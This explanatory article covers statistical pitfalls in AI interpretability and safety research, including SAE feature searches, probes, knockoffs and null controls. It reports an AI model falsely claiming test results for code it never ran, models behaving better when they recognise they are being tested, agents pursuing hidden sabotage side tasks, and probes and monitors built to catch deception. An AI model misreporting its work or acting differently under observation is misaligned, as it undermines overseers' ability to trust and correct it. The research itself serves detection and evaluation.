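False alarms also do harm. If a team retrains a model to refuse more requests in Thai because of a chance result, the model becomes less useful to Thai speakers and no safer. If most alarms are noise, people also stop responding to them. Cherian and Candès prefer false flags to false certificates, which makes sense when a flag leads to further testing, but less sense when it leads directly to a headline or a change in the model.

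Evaluators can also divide the allowed chance of a false positive unequally among slices, as long as they choose the division before seeing the results. If they name the five most dangerous slices in advance, they can use a cutoff of 7 for those and keep 9 for the other 195. The chance of any false positive is still below 5%, and the chance of missing a 14% rate in a given one of the five falls from 74% to 44%.

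## Searching a model's internals for a feature or probe

A sparse autoencoder offers far more candidates than an evaluation suite, and researchers often have only a few hundred examples labelled for the behaviour they want to detect. Noise alone can then make a feature look like an excellent detector.

### Freedman's procedure with 32,768 features

Suppose a researcher collects 400 answers from a model, half of them deceptive, and records how strongly each of 32,768 features fires on each answer. The researcher ranks the features by their correlation with the label, keeps the best 20, trains a probe on those 20 and reports its accuracy on the same 400 answers. Freedman screened noise variables the same way in his 1983 paper, but here there are about 82 candidate variables per observation.

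If every feature is independent noise, each of the best 20 has a correlation of about 0.18 with the label, positive or negative. Any one of them is a poor detector, but a probe that adds up all 20 with the right signs separates the two groups' averages by about 1.7 standard deviations. A cutoff halfway between those averages classifies about 80% of the answers correctly. A probe fitted to the best 100 features would get about 97% right. On fresh answers, both probes would do no better than chance.

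Cross-validation is the usual safeguard against overfitting. The researcher trains the probe on nine tenths of the answers, scores it on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every answer has been held out once. This doesn't help if the researcher ranked the features using all 400 answers, because each held-out answer has already influenced the choice of features. The researcher has to redo the ranking each time, using only the nine tenths.

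Rankings of this kind are common. In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), researchers ranked the features of an 8-billion-parameter model by the difference in average activation between two sets of texts and kept the top few in each direction for every personality trait. They then steered the model with those features. Steering is a new experiment, so it is less circular than scoring the same texts again.

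In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) chose candidate features on 7,063 prompts and measured every effect on 1,755 others. They also disclose that they picked their opening example after seeing the main results, and they state the rule they used to pick it.

### Testing each feature alone

A researcher can also scan the dictionary without training a probe, by testing each feature separately and reporting the best one. The largest of m independent noise z-scores, counting both signs, is at most t with probability

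Pr(largest |z| ≤ t) = (2Φ(t) − 1)^m

Setting this to one half gives the typical size of the winner, and setting it to 0.95 gives the cutoff that noise would exceed in only 5% of searches. The table shows both, along with the typical winner converted to a correlation for 400 examples by dividing by √400 = 20.

| Features searched | Typical largest z, either sign | Its ordinary p-value | Correlation with 400 examples | Cutoff for a 5% family-wise error rate |
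|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 | 0.0014 | 0.16 | 3.9 |
| 32,768 | 4.3 | 0.00002 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| 2.1 million | 5.1 | 0.0000003 | 0.26 | 5.6 |

A feature with a z-score of 4 would be impressive if the researcher had named it beforehand. But if the researcher chose it because it scored highest among 32,768 features, its z-score is slightly lower than the maximum that noise alone would typically produce.

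The Bonferroni cutoff rises slowly with the number of features searched. A feature with a true correlation of 0.3 has a z-score of about 6 with 400 examples, which is enough even after a search through millions. The correction therefore works well for testing features one at a time. It doesn't validate a probe trained on the features that pass, because the probe's accuracy wasn't one of the tests it corrected for.

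Z-scores are also a poor guide for features that rarely fire, and most SAE features don't fire on most texts. If 10,000 of the features each fire on exactly ten of the 400 answers, regardless of whether the answer is deceptive, about nine of them will fire only on deceptive answers by chance. A researcher who reads the ten answers behind one of those features will see a perfect record. A feature with a perfect record has to fire on at least 20 answers to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 features, so testing rarer features requires more examples, however strong the link is.

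### Choosing the best layer

Researchers who train a probe for a property specified in advance must still choose a layer, and many choose the one with the highest score, as Bajwa and Poesio did. Choosing the best layer inflates the score much less than searching through features does, because there are only a few dozen layers and their results are similar.

Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 80% at each of 32 layers, and a researcher tests all 32 versions on the same 200 held-out answers. The standard error of each measured accuracy is 2.8 percentage points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best layer would look about 5.9 points better than it is. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would look about 2.6 points better. Even with independent errors, the best of 32 useless probes would score only about 57%.

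The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of answers and score it on another. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, mostly avoided choosing a layer. They trained lie-detecting probes on 163,016 transcripts, using six layers spread evenly between 30% and 90% of each model's depth. For their simplest probes, they trained one per layer and averaged those whose training error was below a fixed limit. Their more complex probes took all six layers as input.

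They then tested the probes in environments where an AI agent does a task for a user and, in some runs, also follows instructions to complete a hidden side task. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would get 50%. Their strongest probes reached 98.7% in SHADE-Arena (700 runs) and 98.0% in BashArena (3,140 runs). The best monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%.

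Some selection remained. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four probe designs and three wordings of a question they asked the agent after each step. They used a more specific wording in BashArena because the long runs there produced false alarms without it, so results in the test environment influenced the method. Choosing among a dozen combinations can't turn guessing into 98%, so the tests independently confirm that the probes detect sabotage. But the probes' lead over the text monitor in BashArena is 0.4 points, which is small enough for such choices to matter.

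### Knockoffs

Features often fire together, which causes a problem that a Bonferroni correction doesn't address. If deceptive answers contain many apologies, a feature for apologies will correlate with the label and, given enough data, pass any cutoff. *Knockoffs*, which the statisticians Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015, test whether a feature adds information about the label beyond what all the other features provide. The method gives each feature a decoy.

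1. For each feature Xⱼ, generate a synthetic copy X̃ⱼ without looking at the labels. Exchanging any features with their own copies must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The copies therefore have the same correlations with one another as the originals do, and each copy has the same correlations with the other originals as its own original has.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the originals and the copies together. Let βⱼ be the coefficient of the original and β̃ⱼ that of its copy.
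3. For each feature, compute W = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|. A large positive value means that the original was much more useful than its decoy.
4. Choose a target false discovery rate q, and find the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

This t is the *knockoff+ threshold*. Select every feature with W ≥ t.

The copies carry no information about the label beyond that in the originals, because the labels weren't used to make them. If the apology feature matters only through its link with a deception feature, its copy has the same link and is an equally good stand-in. The two are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of noise features at or above t should therefore be about the same as the number at or below −t, which the researcher can count. If 30 features have a W of at least 0.2 and two have a W of −0.2 or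 less, the estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 2)/30, or 10%.

The guarantee requires the extra 1 in the numerator. But with q = 10%, it keeps the ratio too high unless at least ten features pass, so knockoff+ reports either ten or more features or none. This makes it a poor tool for someone who expects to find a single feature for deception.

If a dictionary contains two almost identical deception features, the method may also select neither, because neither adds much to the other. A researcher who wants to find any sign of danger might therefore prefer plain scanning and accept that some of the findings will be apology features.

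The main practical obstacle is step 1, which requires knowing the joint distribution of the features. Researchers often assume that the features are jointly normal. They can then build each copy by adding fresh normal noise to a linear prediction from all the originals, with the noise set so that the means and covariances match.

### Enkhbayar's 129 sentiment features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to Pythia-70M, a small open model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The model's SAE has 32,768 features, too many for a reliable covariance estimate from that many sentences, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. This step doesn't bias the test because it ignored the labels. But, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, it discards features that rarely fire, and a feature for some rare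 dangerous behaviour could easily be among them.

With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. Under the formula, this means at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the highly active features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

The guarantee behind the 129 may not hold, because Enkhbayar generated the copies from a Gaussian approximation, despite writing that the method does not assume normality. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the top ten features fired on only 5.2% of the sentences. A Gaussian copy of such a feature is negative at a rate set by its mean and variance and is almost never exactly zero, so swapping it with the original changes the joint distribution. The copy also reproduces only the linear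 part of the original's relationship with other features. If a noise feature tends to fire alongside a real one in a nonlinear way, the original can be a better proxy for the real feature than the copy is, and W will tend to be positive. The true false discovery rate could then exceed 10%.

The copies are also generated at random, and Enkhbayar used a single seed. Another seed would give different copies and probably a somewhat different list of features. Repeating the procedure with 20 seeds would show which features pass nearly every time.

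A feature that fails the threshold may still be real, because the threshold limits false discoveries but not missed ones. If all 383 unselected features were noise, their values between −0.158 and 0.158 should split evenly around zero, but 203 are positive and about 170 are zero or negative. The surplus of positive values is small enough to be chance, but a few dozen weak but real features would also produce it.

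Enkhbayar reads the most negative W values, down to −0.445, as a sign that those features are "actively misleading" about sentiment. But a noise feature has a negative W half the time, because its copy gets the larger coefficient by chance. The method relies on this when it uses the negative values to estimate how many of the positive ones are false discoveries.

The paper also reports that the average W of the selected features is 5.4 times the average size of W among the unselected ones, and that the two groups' averages differ by 1.79 standard deviations. These figures are weaker evidence of a clean separation than they look, because Enkhbayar formed the groups by sorting on W. Sorting pure normal noise and cutting off the top quarter would give figures of about 2.0 and 2.7. The ratio of 5.4 is still notable, though the usual benchmark of 2 to 3 that Enkhbayar cites is close to what noise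 gives. The difference of 1.79 is smaller than noise would give.

Finally, Enkhbayar reports that a classifier got 77.4% of the sentences right, but only on its training data. How far this is above noise depends on which features the classifier used, and the paper is inconsistent about that. According to a figure caption, it used only the selected features. Freedman kept the best quarter of 50 noise variables and refitted. Doing the same with 512 noise features would give a training accuracy of about 62%, so 77.4% would be well above noise. According to the main text, the classifier used all 512 features and their copies. A linear classifier with 1,024 columns of noise would get about 72% of 4,096 training sentences right, or somewhat less with the penalty Enkhbayar used.

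Sentiment is easy to detect, and many of the 129 features probably track it. Enkhbayar expects features that pass to replicate on new data from the same source. The 4,096 sentences came from a larger labelled set, so running the selected features on the remaining sentences would quickly test whether they replicate.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Safety researchers who search a dictionary of features usually rely on follow-up experiments instead of a formal correction. A follow-up independently confirms a finding if the researchers fix the feature and the measurement first, then run it on prompts or models they didn't use to choose either one. By this standard, even the best-known searches have produced both strong and weak evidence.

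*Emergent misalignment* occurs when developers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, and it starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind it in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their search had three stages:

- They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
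- They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000, by adding a fixed multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
- They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, used the highest one that kept incoherence at or below 10%, and ended with ten features.

The most effective feature was number 10 in the original ranking. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature because it activates most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters.

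Every stage used the same 44 prompts, so the selected features' scores are probably somewhat too high. But luck is unlikely to explain the main result, because models fine-tuned on good advice generally score zero on these prompts, which leaves little noise that could produce a high score by chance. Steering experiments also showed that pushing against the feature in misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

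The rise in feature 10 perfectly separates misaligned from aligned models, but this evidence is partly circular because the models Wang and colleagues analysed include the nine used to produce the ranking. A better check was to repeat the ranking on examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. Eight of the ten features were again in the top 1,000, and the toxic persona feature came 58th. If the original ranking had been noise, the expected number of these ten features in the top 1,000 would be about 0.005. This rules out luck in the choice of prompts, but not a peculiarity of the nine models, which were the same in both rankings.

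The test on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to ignore its rules, used new data. Wang and colleagues had noticed that feature 10 fires on jailbreaks in a chat dataset, and suspected that it responds to those that give the model a new persona. They tested it on 15,000 jailbreak prompts from another dataset and 15,000 harmless prompts. The feature distinguished persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. This independently confirms their interpretation of the feature, but doesn't show that the feature causes misalignment.

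The paper's most useful evidence comes from new models, where a feature chosen earlier was more active in two cases of problems that the original test did not detect. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, feature 10 became more active with as little as 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only with 25% to 75% bad data. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more deceptive, although that model too scored zero on the 44 prompts.

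Feature 10 was not very active in some models that were fine-tuned on human-written data and gave a mix of malicious and incoherent answers. Wang and colleagues think this behavior is probably a different phenomenon, which is plausible, but a developer who monitored only feature 10 would have missed it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extended the search by inducing misalignment in four models with three datasets. Between 7% and 27% of the features changed in activation, and the researchers selected about 30 per model for steering. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became stronger in every model. This agreement is good evidence that the pattern isn't an accident of one search. It is somewhat weaker than it looks, though, because the researchers sorted features into categories after seeing which had changed, and familiar themes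 are easy to find in a long list.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoided this problem by extracting a persona direction before training any misaligned model, so the misaligned models could not influence the choice of direction. It then tested whether the direction was necessary and sufficient for misalignment, each time against a matched random control. This is the closest of the three to independent confirmation. It supports the general claim that misaligned models draw on a persona they already contained, rather than the specific claim about feature 10 in GPT-4o.

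### Evaluation awareness inside Claude

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a similar search before a release. The model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, and Anthropic wanted to know whether recognizing tests partly explained its good behavior. Researchers compared an early snapshot with the final model and ranked SAE features by how much their activation had risen. The features' index numbers go above one million, so the dictionary has at least a million features.

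The published table lists the top ten features for each of six sets of prompts. Many are mundane, such as a feature for colons in structured data. Anthropic singled out four features, which represent fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. These four recur in the lists for misalignment tests. For ordinary chat questions, most of the top ten were features for chat formatting, which suggests that the rise was specific to the tests. Still, people chose the interesting entries by reading the lists, and no correction can account for that.

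Anthropic added six features found by ad hoc methods and four directions computed from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". It then suppressed each of the 14 in turn while the model responded to 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. The model misbehaved in none of them without suppression. Suppressing a feature or direction mostly produced a rate of zero or between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Researchers tuned the strength of the suppression by hand to get the largest effects that didn't seriously degrade the model's answers.

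A split of nine cases to none gives a p-value of 0.004 in a paired test, but 0.055 after a Bonferroni correction for 14 directions. The comparison with ten random SAE features of the same strength is more important. Suppressing those features produced no misbehaviour, which is evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave.

However, ten random features are too few to show that one particular feature stands out. A feature named in advance that was no different from the random ones would still have a 1/11 (9%) chance of having the largest effect of the 11. If ten features were chosen and they were no different from random ones, the best of them would beat all ten random features half the time. Reducing that to 5% by ranking alone would take 190 random features. Comparing the two groups is more informative. If five of the ten chosen features caused some misbehaviour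 and none of the ten random ones did, the probability of such a split by chance would be 1.6%.

Further tests gave mixed results. Suppression produced one or a few cases of misbehaviour on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and none on a set about financial crimes. In 50 simulated conversations run by an AI auditor, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, far more than suppressing random features did. This is reasonably good confirmation for this feature because Anthropic had selected it earlier using other prompts, although researchers changed the steering strength before this test.

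Anthropic also checked whether the features predict behaviour when nobody interferes with the model. It sampled ten responses from the early snapshot for each of the 100 scenarios. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. The same scenarios had helped to select them, so this result may slightly overstate how well the features predict misbehaviour.

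*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic suppressed similar directions in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, and again reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but this time with little effect on misbehaviour. Anthropic had changed the training, and Hua suspects that the newer model relied less on recognising tests as a reminder to behave. If so, the finding about Sonnet 4.5 could still be correct, but developers would need to repeat the experiment for every model.

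By 2026, Anthropic had automated much of the search. For the Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card, it gave an AI investigator a tool that turns the model's activations at any token into a plain-English description. The investigator looked for places where these descriptions differed from what the model had written. It worked through transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

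In one coding session, the model wrote that its new strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs. According to the descriptions at those words, it had never run anything. The session had no tools for running code, so the claim was certainly false, and readers can verify that without the descriptions. The descriptions also suggest that the model represented the claim as invented.

In another transcript, the model gave sensible emotional support over many simulated months, while the descriptions repeatedly presented the conversation as a graded exercise. This finding is harder to assess because a long conversation contains thousands of tokens to search, and Anthropic doesn't report how many the investigator examined or how often the tool produces such descriptions for ordinary conversations. To estimate that rate, Anthropic could run the same investigator on a random sample of unflagged transcripts,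 without telling it which ones they were. Until then, these findings are leads for further testing, and Anthropic doesn't treat them as signs of serious misalignment.

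## Wrong comparisons and causal claims that correction does not fix

A *null control* is an analysis run where the effect cannot exist, to check for false findings. The best-known example comes from neuroscience, where correction for multiple comparisons removed the false findings. Similar experiments on language models have produced false findings that correction does not remove.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

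Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels. Researchers test each voxel for a difference between task and rest. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. With an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

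Chance alone would produce about 8 significant voxels if they were independent. But the researchers had smoothed the images, as was standard, which makes the signals in neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, so false positives clump into something that looks like an active brain region. After correction for either the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, no voxels remained significant, even at the 25% level.

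In the journal version of their poster, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted how often other researchers made this correction. In *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 relevant articles from 2008 did so, but at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers did. Bennett and colleagues also warn that correction doesn't remove the winner's curse from correlations reported for selected voxels.

Many readers have since cited the dead salmon study as proof that brain scans are unreliable. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) blame the study's only picture, which shows the voxels before correction. The original data are lost, but they scanned another dead salmon and got the same result.

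They also describe a less familiar error from comparing lists of significant results. About 70 teams analysed the same brain scans, and their maps of significant regions overlapped little, even though most of their maps were strongly correlated before they applied a threshold. An effect just above the cutoff in one analysis and just below it in another looks like a disagreement. Two labs that compare their lists of significant sparse autoencoder features could make the same mistake, and a stricter correction could make it worse. The labs would do better to compare the estimated effects of all the features.

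### Sentiment in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights. The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews into this untrained network and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they took the directions along which the activations varied most and correlated each one with whether the review was positive. They found significant correlations across the layers. The researchers deliberately applied no correction, and they don't expect these weak correlations to survive one.

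A simple probe trained on each layer of the random network also predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation. Correction doesn't remove this result, and fresh data wouldn't either, because the probe really can tell positive reviews from negative ones. Even a random network gives each word its own vector and passes much of that information on, so the average over a sentence is roughly a mixture of its words' vectors. A probe can find a direction that points towards the vectors for "boring" and "awful" and away from the one for "wonderful". The information comes from the words in the review, which the network has only encoded at random.

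Comparing the probe with guessing is a mistake. A deception probe could pass the same weak test if half its training prompts told the model to lie and half told it to be honest. The probe could do well by detecting the word "lie", which would also be detectable in a random network's activations.

Other methods besides probes have this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists earlier work in which sparse autoencoders produced seemingly interpretable features from random networks, and in which maps of the "important" parts of an image still looked plausible after researchers randomised the network's weights.

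### A test against random networks

The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones:

1. Train a probe on the trained network's activations and record its score on held-out examples.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones, train a new probe on the same examples and record its score.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are scores from B random networks.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of random-network scores at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

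As with Anthropic's steering features and the ten random ones, a trained network that was just another random draw would rank first against B random networks with probability 1/(B + 1). This is also the smallest p-value the test can give, which is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

The researchers ran the test with 100 random networks on three properties, using BERT for the first two and Pythia-160M, a small open model, for the third.

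| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 sentences | Every layer beats guessing, but none beats the random networks |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | The final layers beat the random networks by about 25 standard deviations |

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the first result. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample or a different way of combining the words might have made that advantage significant. The outer layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the words themselves.

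The third result is a modest gain, even though it measures 25 standard deviations. The researchers kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent words before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers did slightly better. Random networks all score nearly the same, so their standard deviation is small and even a modest gain spans many standard deviations. The size of the gain is more informative than the number of standard deviations, especially since nobody doubts that the trained network differs from a random one.

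Testing every layer is another multiple comparison. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. With 100, Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% could report layers, but never fewer than three at once. The researcher can instead record only the maximum, as in the permutation test for slices. For each network, trained or random, the researcher measures how many standard deviations each layer's score lies above that layer's average over all 101 networks, and keeps the largest value. The trained network's maximum then gets a single rank among the 101, so 100 random networks are enough.

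The p-value also accounts only for chance in the choice of random weights. All the networks process the same sentences, so it does not measure how much the result would vary with different sentences. A claim about other texts needs a separate measure of uncertainty, for example from resampling the sentences.

### Choosing what to randomise

A researcher can randomise other things besides the weights, and each choice tests a different claim.

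| What the researcher changes | What beating this control supports |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | The activations contain some information about the property |
| Randomise all the weights | Training made the property easier to read |
| Randomise the layers but keep the trained embeddings | The layers add something to what the individual words convey |
| Rotate a layer's activations at random | The finding depends on particular units, and not just on the layer as a whole |
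| Use an earlier training snapshot | Later training strengthened the property |

Most of these controls take little compute. Researchers can rotate activations or shuffle labels without retraining the language model, and they can reuse stored activations.

For a safety monitor, the most useful comparison is often with a system that reads only the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage probes beat the best text monitors by at most one percentage point. That margin is a much better measure of what the activations add than the probes' lead over random guessing.

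### Two pathways that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The sample is too small, or the researcher searched without correcting for it.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits poorly. A single direction, for example, may not capture a behaviour that the model represents in several unrelated ways.
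- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** A probe shows that a property is readable, and the researcher concludes that the model computes or uses it.

The untrained BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Standard statistical methods address estimation error, and controls such as random networks reveal many mismatches. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem because neither remedy resolves it.

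Its example is a tiny network with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A researcher wants to find the *circuit*, the part of the network that computes the output. The usual check is to switch off everything outside a proposed circuit by setting it to 0 and see whether the output stays the same. In 2024, Shi and colleagues added hypothesis tests to checks of this kind, and the paper describes their work as the closest forerunner of its own test.

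Suppose X equals 1 with probability 1/2. The table shows how often each proposed circuit gives a different output from the full network, first on ordinary inputs and then when the researcher forces one node to 1.

| Proposed circuit | Ordinary inputs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both nodes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

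Three circuits fit perfectly on ordinary inputs. The example has no noise, so a larger sample or a stricter threshold would not distinguish them. Only the two extra interventions show that both nodes matter. When the researcher forces B to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only A still outputs 0.

Redundancy of this kind can also make a component look irrelevant. If a developer suppresses A alone, the output doesn't change, because B takes over. Similarly, if a model had two pathways for deception, a developer who suppressed them one at a time could conclude that neither was involved. The interventions to try are obvious in this small network, but in a large one the backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance how to expose it.

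### Objections to the statistical view

Some researchers think these failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper's response is that many of the fixes so far, such as limits on a probe's complexity and comparisons with random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time.

Others hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that research should aim to find it. The paper doesn't dispute this, but points out that finding the true algorithm requires evidence that rules out other candidates. The example supports this point, because its network has a true structure that ordinary inputs are not enough to discover.

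Choosing the simplest explanation that fits also fails here. A alone and B alone are equally simple and both wrong, and the correct circuit is the largest of the three.

Researchers can also avoid causal claims. The paper cites Bordt and colleagues, who treat explanations as descriptive statistics, much as an average describes a set of numbers. This works for a claim that a certain feature is more active in deceptive answers, but not for a claim that the feature makes the model deceive.

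For safety work, the most persuasive view is that an explanation should be judged by its usefulness. A developer who wants an alarm for sabotage can use either of two probes that catch it equally well, even if they imply different explanations of the model. According to the paper, a test of usefulness also needs a null control and a measure of uncertainty. Two explanations can also agree on every test example and disagree on new ones, so a developer who relies on a probe has to keep testing it as the model and its uses change, whether or not anyone knows why it works.

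The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

### Associations that mispredict interventions

Researchers often find a feature by its association with a behaviour, then steer or suppress the feature to try to change the behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested whether the association predicts the intervention's effect. They used four language models, each with a sparse autoencoder, and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They handled the search for features properly, by controlling the false discovery rate during selection and measuring effects on prompts they had not used for selection.

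They compared two predictions of how an intervention changes the log-probability of the correct answer. One comes from a regression of that log-probability on the feature's activation across prompts. The regression's slope, multiplied by the average change in activation, gives the *probe-implied change*. The other uses the model's *gradient*, which measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation. If Δ is the change that an intervention makes to the activations H, and F is the output, the predicted effect is

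average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

A single backward pass through the model per prompt is enough to compute it.

When Guo and colleagues switched off one feature at a time, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. The probe-implied change predicted it in only 17–35%. The researchers counted a prediction of exactly zero as wrong, so these lower figures don't mean that association is worse than a coin toss. Their probe read only the last position of the prompt, so it predicted no effect for the many features that fired only at earlier positions. In the 331 cases where both methods predicted a non-negligible effect, they agreed on its sign 217 times, or about two thirds. Even then, the probe's prediction was typically 7 to 11 times as large as the gradient's.

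Probes that averaged over all positions no longer missed those features, but they still overestimated the effects. When Guo and colleagues instead picked features for their large regression slopes and perturbed each slightly, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the actual effect.

One reason a regression slope can differ from a causal effect is that features move together in natural text, like the apology and deception features that knockoffs are used to tell apart. Suppose the two always fire with the same strength, but only the deception feature affects the output. If its true effect is 1, a regression on the apology feature alone also gives a slope of 1, even though changing only the apology feature would not affect the output. The apology feature could still help detect deception, but suppressing it would not make the model more honest.

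The slope across prompts can also differ from the model's sensitivity at any one prompt, because the response is curved. When researchers switch a feature off, the size of the change varies from prompt to prompt and may be largest where the model is most or least sensitive. Guo and colleagues prove that these differences, along with the difference caused by features moving together, account for the whole gap.

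They also prove a more general limit. Natural prompts show how the output responds only along the directions in which activations naturally vary, so no statistic computed from those prompts can determine the effect of a push in another direction. In their data, almost all of a typical push lay outside the observed directions. This is not very surprising, because each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members and so could cover at most 10 of the many hundreds of dimensions. A safety researcher who has only a few examples of a rare behaviour faces the same problem.

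Gradients describe the effects of tiny changes, so they can be wrong about large ones. When Guo and colleagues pushed a feature by as much as its highest observed activation, the gradient gave the right sign in 93–98% of cases. At five times that distance, its prediction was off by more than half for most of the features their procedure selected. Safety researchers often steer strongly to get a visible effect, so they should use gradients to choose candidates and then run the intervention itself.

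### Controls that reject every null

A large effect from switching off a feature doesn't show that the feature means what researchers say it means, because switching it off may just make the model's predictions worse in general. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines this problem by distinguishing two kinds of test. A *descriptive test* measures a property of the candidate, such as its association with a concept. A *consequence test* checks something else that should be true if the interpretation is right.

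An example from physics shows how a descriptive test can fail. Scientists often describe a complicated system with simplified variables and require that those variables predict their own future. A description that maps every state of the system to zero meets this requirement, since zero is always followed by zero. It passed on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems, and the other five were numerical failures. A second test, which checked whether the description preserved measurable quantities, rejected it every time. On 24 artificial systems with known answers, the self-prediction test alone accepted 47 of 72 empty descriptions. The two tests together accepted none of the 72 and all 24 genuine descriptions.

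The paper found a similar weakness in *linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a popular measure of similarity between two networks. A developer who wants to carry a deception probe from a small model to a large one needs a mapping between their activations, but CKA compares the two sets of activations without using the mapping. When the researchers rotated a good mapping at random, its R² on held-out text fell from 0.82 to −0.96, while CKA stayed at 0.61. A rule that accepted a mapping if either score exceeded 0.5 accepted 12 of 20 false mappings. The researchers also ran a consequence test, in which they changed one model's activations, carried the change to the other model through the mapping, and checked whether both models' outputs shifted in the same way. This test rejected all 20 false mappings and accepted the genuine one in each of the four pairs of models.

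The sparse autoencoder experiment is the most relevant to AI evaluation, because its descriptive test rejected every null feature and still left the interpretation open. The researchers trained four autoencoders on two small Pythia models and matched each feature with the next token whose frequency rose most, relative to its usual rate, when the feature fired. A feature passed if its token was more than four times as common as usual. None of the 16 null features passed, including random directions and scrambled versions of real features.

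The researchers then took the 150 features with the strongest associations from each autoencoder and removed each one's contribution on separate text. If a feature is specific to a token, its removal should make that token harder to predict, and by more than it affects other text. They computed

S = (increase in loss on the token − increase in loss elsewhere) / standard error

and counted a feature as supported if S was above 1.96 and the loss on its token rose. They ran the same test on control features that fired about as often and as strongly but had a different top token.

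Of the 405 testable features, 45% were supported (95% interval, 29% to 58%), compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. A strong association is therefore useful evidence of a specific effect, but more than half of the conclusions a researcher drew from association alone would have lacked support from this test.

The test may have missed the effects of some unsupported features. To check its sensitivity, the researchers removed directions that should affect the token according to the model's gradient. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions but supported only 40% of the features, so missed effects of that strength would account for few of the unsupported features. Weaker effects would be easier to miss. In the larger model, the check failed. At one layer, removing the gradient direction usually harmed other predictions more than the intended one, so the test's sensitivity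 there is unknown.

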